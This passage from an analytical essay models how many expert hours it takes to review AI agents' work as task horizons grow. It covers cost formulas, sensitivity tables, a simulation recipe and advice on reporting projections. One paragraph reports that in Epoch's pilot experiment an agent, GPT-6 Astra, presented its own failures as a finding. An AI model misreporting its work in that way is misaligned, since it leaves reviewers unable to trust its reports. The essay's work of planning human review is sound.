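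Formal proofs allow the strongest kind of automatic check, because a program can verify every step. OpenAI included formal versions of many proofs when it released a set of mathematical results on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, and that the company revised fourteen more that day and made further fixes later in the month. Even with a proof checker, someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and to check whatever has no formal version.

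Asking the agent for a shorter deliverable saves time only if the expert can trust what it leaves out. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failures as a finding, so a one-page summary would have been quick to read but wrong. A shorter program is different because the expert can still inspect all of it. If the agent wrote the billing module in 1,000 lines instead of 2,000, an expert who read 200 lines an hour would save 5 hours.

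### How the cost of review could limit task length

If long tasks are expensive to review, people may choose to delegate shorter ones. If an engineer takes over after one failed attempt, the earlier formula, divided by task length, gives the expert hours per hour of work:

R/T + (1 − p)

Longer tasks fail more often, which raises the second term. But reviewing even a short task requires some preparation, so very short tasks raise the first term. The task length that requires the fewest expert hours is somewhere in between.

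In the earlier example, a 7-hour task needs 1 hour of preparation and 0.75 hours of checking, and only the checking time grows with the length of the task. With a 40-hour horizon and the logistic success curve used earlier, expert time per hour of work is lowest for tasks of about 7.5 hours. Delegating tasks of that length takes the company's engineers 43% as long as doing the work themselves, compared with 63% for 40-hour tasks.

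Dividing the work also takes time, so the second pair of columns below adds 9 hours per task for writing the specification and fitting the result into the rest of the system. These hours aren't review, but they make short tasks less attractive. The horizon doubles every 4 months.

| | Horizon | Cheapest task | Its review | Cheapest task, with 9 hours for dividing | Its review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
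| Dec 2026 | 40 hours | 7.5 hours | 1.8 hours | 47 hours | 6 hours |
| Dec 2027 | 320 hours | 17 hours | 2.8 hours | 70 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Dec 2028 | 2,560 hours | 42 hours | 5.5 hours | 154 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Dec 2029 | 20,480 hours | 108 hours | 12.6 hours | 381 hours | 42 hours |

Over the three years, the cheapest task length grows 14-fold in the first case and 8-fold in the second, while the horizon grows 512-fold. The pass-through is 0.43 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, close to the one third assumed earlier for the median task. The company uses most of the agents' progress to reduce failures. In the first case, the success rate at the cheapest length rises from 81% to 99%.

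Reviewing the cheapest task in December 2029 takes 12.6 or 42 hours, instead of the thousands projected for a task at the horizon. These figures depend heavily on the success curve for tasks far shorter than the horizon, where a few impossible or badly specified tasks could keep the success rate well below 99%. They also rest on the assumption that the company can divide its work into pieces of any length at a fixed cost per piece. If the pieces interact so much that dividing a large system takes hundreds of hours, delegating it whole could still be cheaper.

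A lower review ratio wouldn't necessarily lead people to delegate longer tasks. Halving the checking time per hour of work wouldn't change the cheapest task length, because total checking time is the same however the company divides the work. Halving the preparation time would make shorter tasks more attractive. AI help would encourage longer tasks mainly if it saved more time on large reviews than on small ones, but the Copilot data show the opposite pattern.

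So far, the time review takes hasn't stopped people from asking for longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users asked Codex for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users who requested a task of over eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first part of the year. Both figures include users who made only one such request, even if it failed, so a user's typical task could still be short.

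People also choose tasks that suit the agent. Some developers told METR that they attempted different types of tasks when they had agents, to use AI's strengths. If people favour work that is easy to check, the ratio measured on delegated tasks will be lower than the ratio for the company's other work. The measured ratio would then rise as the company ran out of easily checked work and delegated more of the rest.

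## Varying all the inputs together

Hours per accepted task (R/p, when an expert reviews every attempt) and hours per task produced (s × R) should stay separate, because nobody accepts or rejects the tasks that go unreviewed.

Some inputs multiply the result and others change its growth rate, so it is hard to compare their effects in hours. Taking logarithms to base 2 converts every effect into doublings:

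log2(R/p) = log2(r × A) + b × (log2(T0/A) + c × t/D) − log2(p)

In the worked case for December 2027, with D at 4 months and a success rate of 50%, the formula gives 0.81 + 1 × (2.51 + 3) + 1 = 7.32 doublings from one hour, or 160 hours per accepted task. For hours per task produced, log2(s) replaces −log2(p).

### Which inputs matter most

Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their worked-case values, with D at 4 months and the pass-through c at 1. The last two columns show how many doublings the change adds to the hours.

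| Input | Change | Dec 2027 | Dec 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent (b) | 0.5 to 1.2 | +3.9 | +8.1 |
| Sampled share (s) | 1 to 0.01 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| Pass-through (c) | 1/3 to 1 | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| Doubling time (D) | 7 to 4 months | +1.3 | +3.9 |
| Review ratio (r) | 0.1 to 0.5 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Starting horizon (T0) | 20 to 100 hours | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| Success rate (p) | 0.8 to 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

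The sampled share has the largest effect in 2027, but a company chooses it. Among the uncertain inputs, the exponent matters most at both dates. The doubling time matters less than the review ratio until about October 2028, and more after that.

An error in the review ratio, starting horizon or success rate changes the result by the same factor at every date. An error in the doubling time has no effect at the start, but its effect grows every month. The exponent b affects even today's figure, because a 40-hour task is already 2.5 doublings longer than the 7-hour anchor. Raising b from 0.5 to 1.2 therefore adds 1.8 doublings to today's review hours, and more as tasks get longer.

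The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each input. A ratio between 0.1 and 0.5 assumes a fairly thorough review. The ratios in the studies described earlier differ about fortyfold, or 5.3 doublings, and with that range the ratio would matter more than the exponent in December 2027. The inputs also interact. If the horizon doubles every 7 months instead of every 4, raising b from 0.5 to 1.2 adds only 3.0 doublings by December 2027 and 5.4 by December 2029.

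Even with a perfect estimate of the average growth rate, the forecast would have some error. Farmer and Lafond (2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*) tested forecasts on the cost histories of 53 technologies. They modeled each period's change as a constant drift plus a random shock. The forecast error from misestimating the drift grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. The shocks also accumulate, but if they are independent, their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of time.

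Fitting this model to the six METR horizons listed earlier gives a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 doublings from each source by December 2029. This estimate is probably too high because the model treats measurement errors as lasting shocks, and it is based on only five gaps between models. But it suggests that random changes in the pace of progress could matter about as much as error in the estimated trend.

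### Running a simulation

The simplest way to combine the inputs is to set them all to their lowest or highest values. With the ranges above for D, b, r and p, review takes between 4 and 690 hours per accepted task in December 2027, and between 12 and 101,000 hours in December 2029. These ranges are too wide to plan with, and the extremes are unlikely. If four independent inputs each have a 10% chance of exceeding a given high value, the chance that all four do is 1 in 10,000.

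A simulation draws many plausible combinations of input values. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a useful template, although it forecasts AI R&D automation rather than review hours. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the model it simplifies, and gives a range for most of them. It draws values from triangular distributions, so values near the peak are most likely and values near the ends are rare.

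For review hours, the steps are:

1. Fix the company's own choices: which tasks the projection covers, how strict the review is and what share of tasks experts review.
2. Draw the starting horizon from a lognormal distribution, for example one with a median of 40 hours and an 80% chance of being between 20 and 80.
3. Draw a doubling time, and calculate the horizon and the task length at the chosen date.
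4. Draw average review times for two task lengths, such as 7 and 40 hours, and calculate r and b from them.
5. Calculate the success rate from the task length and the horizon, using the success curve.
6. Calculate R and R/p.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 10,000 times and sort the results for each figure. The 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th values are approximately the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile.
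8. Hold one input at several fixed values while drawing the others, to see how far the median moves.

The average of the draws would be a poor headline figure, because a few extreme draws can dominate it. For example, if the draws' logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 doublings, the average is almost nine times the median.

The median starting horizon of 40 hours could be adjusted in either direction. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in task lengths could reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, because the longest estimated task lengths are probably too high, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Applying both corrections, using the 30% estimate for the first, would change the 40 hours by between −10% and +3%, so 40 is still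 a reasonable median.

The doubling time is harder to sample because the two cases come from different periods and their intervals don't overlap. METR's interval for models since 2023 is 3.5 to 5.3 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an interval of 5.5 to 7.9 months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Running the simulation once for each case is better than sampling from a single distribution. Anyone who combines the cases should state how much weight each one gets.

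A third run could change the doubling time partway through. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that horizon growth is proportional to growth in computing power, unless AI can rapidly improve its own software without more computing power. In its illustrative scenario, a slowdown in computing growth delays AI with a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. If growth in computing power halved at the end of 2027, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 8, and the horizon in December 2029 would be 2,560 hours instead of 20,480.

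Accelerating growth should also be run separately. In the larger model that METR simplified, changing the parameter for acceleration in horizons can move the date when AI automates coding from 2028 to 2049. If the main simulation included such an uncertain parameter, the band would mostly reflect one guess.

### Inputs that move together

METR's template draws most of its parameters independently. For review hours, independent draws would often combine values that don't belong together.

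The review ratio r and the exponent b, for example, are linked because both are calculated from the measured review time for shorter tasks. Suppose reviews actually average 1.75 hours for 7-hour tasks and 10 hours for 40-hour tasks, but a company measures 2.1 hours for the 7-hour tasks. Its ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and its exponent falls from 1 to 0.90, so the projected review of a 20,480-hour task drops from 5,120 hours to about 2,670. Drawing the ratio and exponent independently could pair 0.30 with an exponent of 1 and give 6,144 hours, which doesn't match the company's measurements. Drawing the two review times and calculating r and b from them, as in step 4, avoids such mismatches.

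Task length and success rate are also linked. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months and a company's 40-hour tasks grow a third as fast, doubling every 12 months. In December 2027 the tasks will be 80 hours long and the horizon will be 320 hours. The success curve used earlier gives a success rate of 77% at that length, so an accepted task takes 26 hours of review. Keeping the success rate at 50% would instead give 40 hours.

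The steepness of the success curve should come from the same fit as the horizon. When METR recalculated the results as if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Sampling the two horizons separately would miss this link. A company could also use the same steepness for every model, the approach that best predicted held-out tasks in METR's comparison.

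Since fixed preparation time matters less as tasks get longer, the simulation can also let the exponent rise with task length.

If AI help lowers the review ratio, the ratio probably falls faster when the horizon doubles faster, since better models both extend the horizon and help reviewers. Suppose the ratio halves once for every three doublings of the horizon. At b = 1, a review in December 2029 then takes 640 hours if the horizon doubles every 4 months and 108 hours if it doubles every 7. Swapping the rates at which the ratio falls between these two cases would widen the range to between 44 and 1,560 hours. The link is plausible, but no one has measured its strength, so it is worth running the simulation with and without it.

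The sampled share should stay out of the random draw, because otherwise the band would mix uncertainty about future reviews with the company's indecision about its own policy. If the company fixes the share, it can multiply each percentile of R by s. If it fixes the review budget instead, the simulation determines the share. With 300 expert hours and 30 tasks a week, the share is 10/R, or all tasks when R is below 10, so experts review fewer tasks when R is high.

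### Signs of a bad projection

- It gives a single headline number. Farmer and Lafond warn that when uncertainty is large, point forecasts "can even be dangerous if they are taken too seriously". A projection of 5,120 hours for December 2029 hides a range of 95 to 25,300 hours from the exponent alone.
- It gives a review ratio without an anchor length, so nobody can apply the ratio to other task lengths unless b is 1.
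- It treats 50% success as completion. Malo and colleagues project that agents will reach a work month at 50% success in September 2027, but at 80% success only in September 2028, even on their faster trend.
- Its band reflects only the fit of the trend line. For the work month at 50% success, Malo and colleagues' band runs from April 2027 to February 2028. Their own fit to the longer-term trend gives November 2028, nine months after the band ends. They state that the band leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

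A band that covers more sources of error can still omit the largest ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* tested how the choice of tasks, models and statistical methods affects the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon. Its 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, but a 4-month doubling time from the worked case's starting point reaches that horizon in August 2027. As the paper acknowledged, its sensitivity analysis omitted future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world tasks, which caused most of the uncertainty.

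### How to report a projection

A projection should state its inputs, their sources and which of the three kinds of hours it estimates. This form shows the worked case for December 2027, with a range for the exponent instead of percentiles, which require a simulation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 2027 |
| Task | One task at the 50% horizon: 131 hours if D is 7 months, 320 if D is 4 |
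| Review | Whole task, up to the verdict, excluding repair |
| Starting horizon | 40 hours in December 2026, from press reports of test results |
| Doubling time | 7 or 4 months, assumed to stay constant |
| Review ratio and anchor | 0.25 at 7 hours, a rounded assumption |
| Scaling exponent | 1, assumed |
| Success rate | 50%, assumed to match a reviewer's standard |
| Sampled share | Every task, chosen |
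| Hours per task reviewed | 33 or 80 |
| Hours per task produced | 33 or 80, because experts review every task |
| Hours per accepted task | 66 or 160, if failures are independent |
| Hours per task reviewed, b from 0.5 to 1.2 | 7.6 to 59, or 12 to 172 |
| 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile | To be filled in after a simulation, separately for each doubling time |
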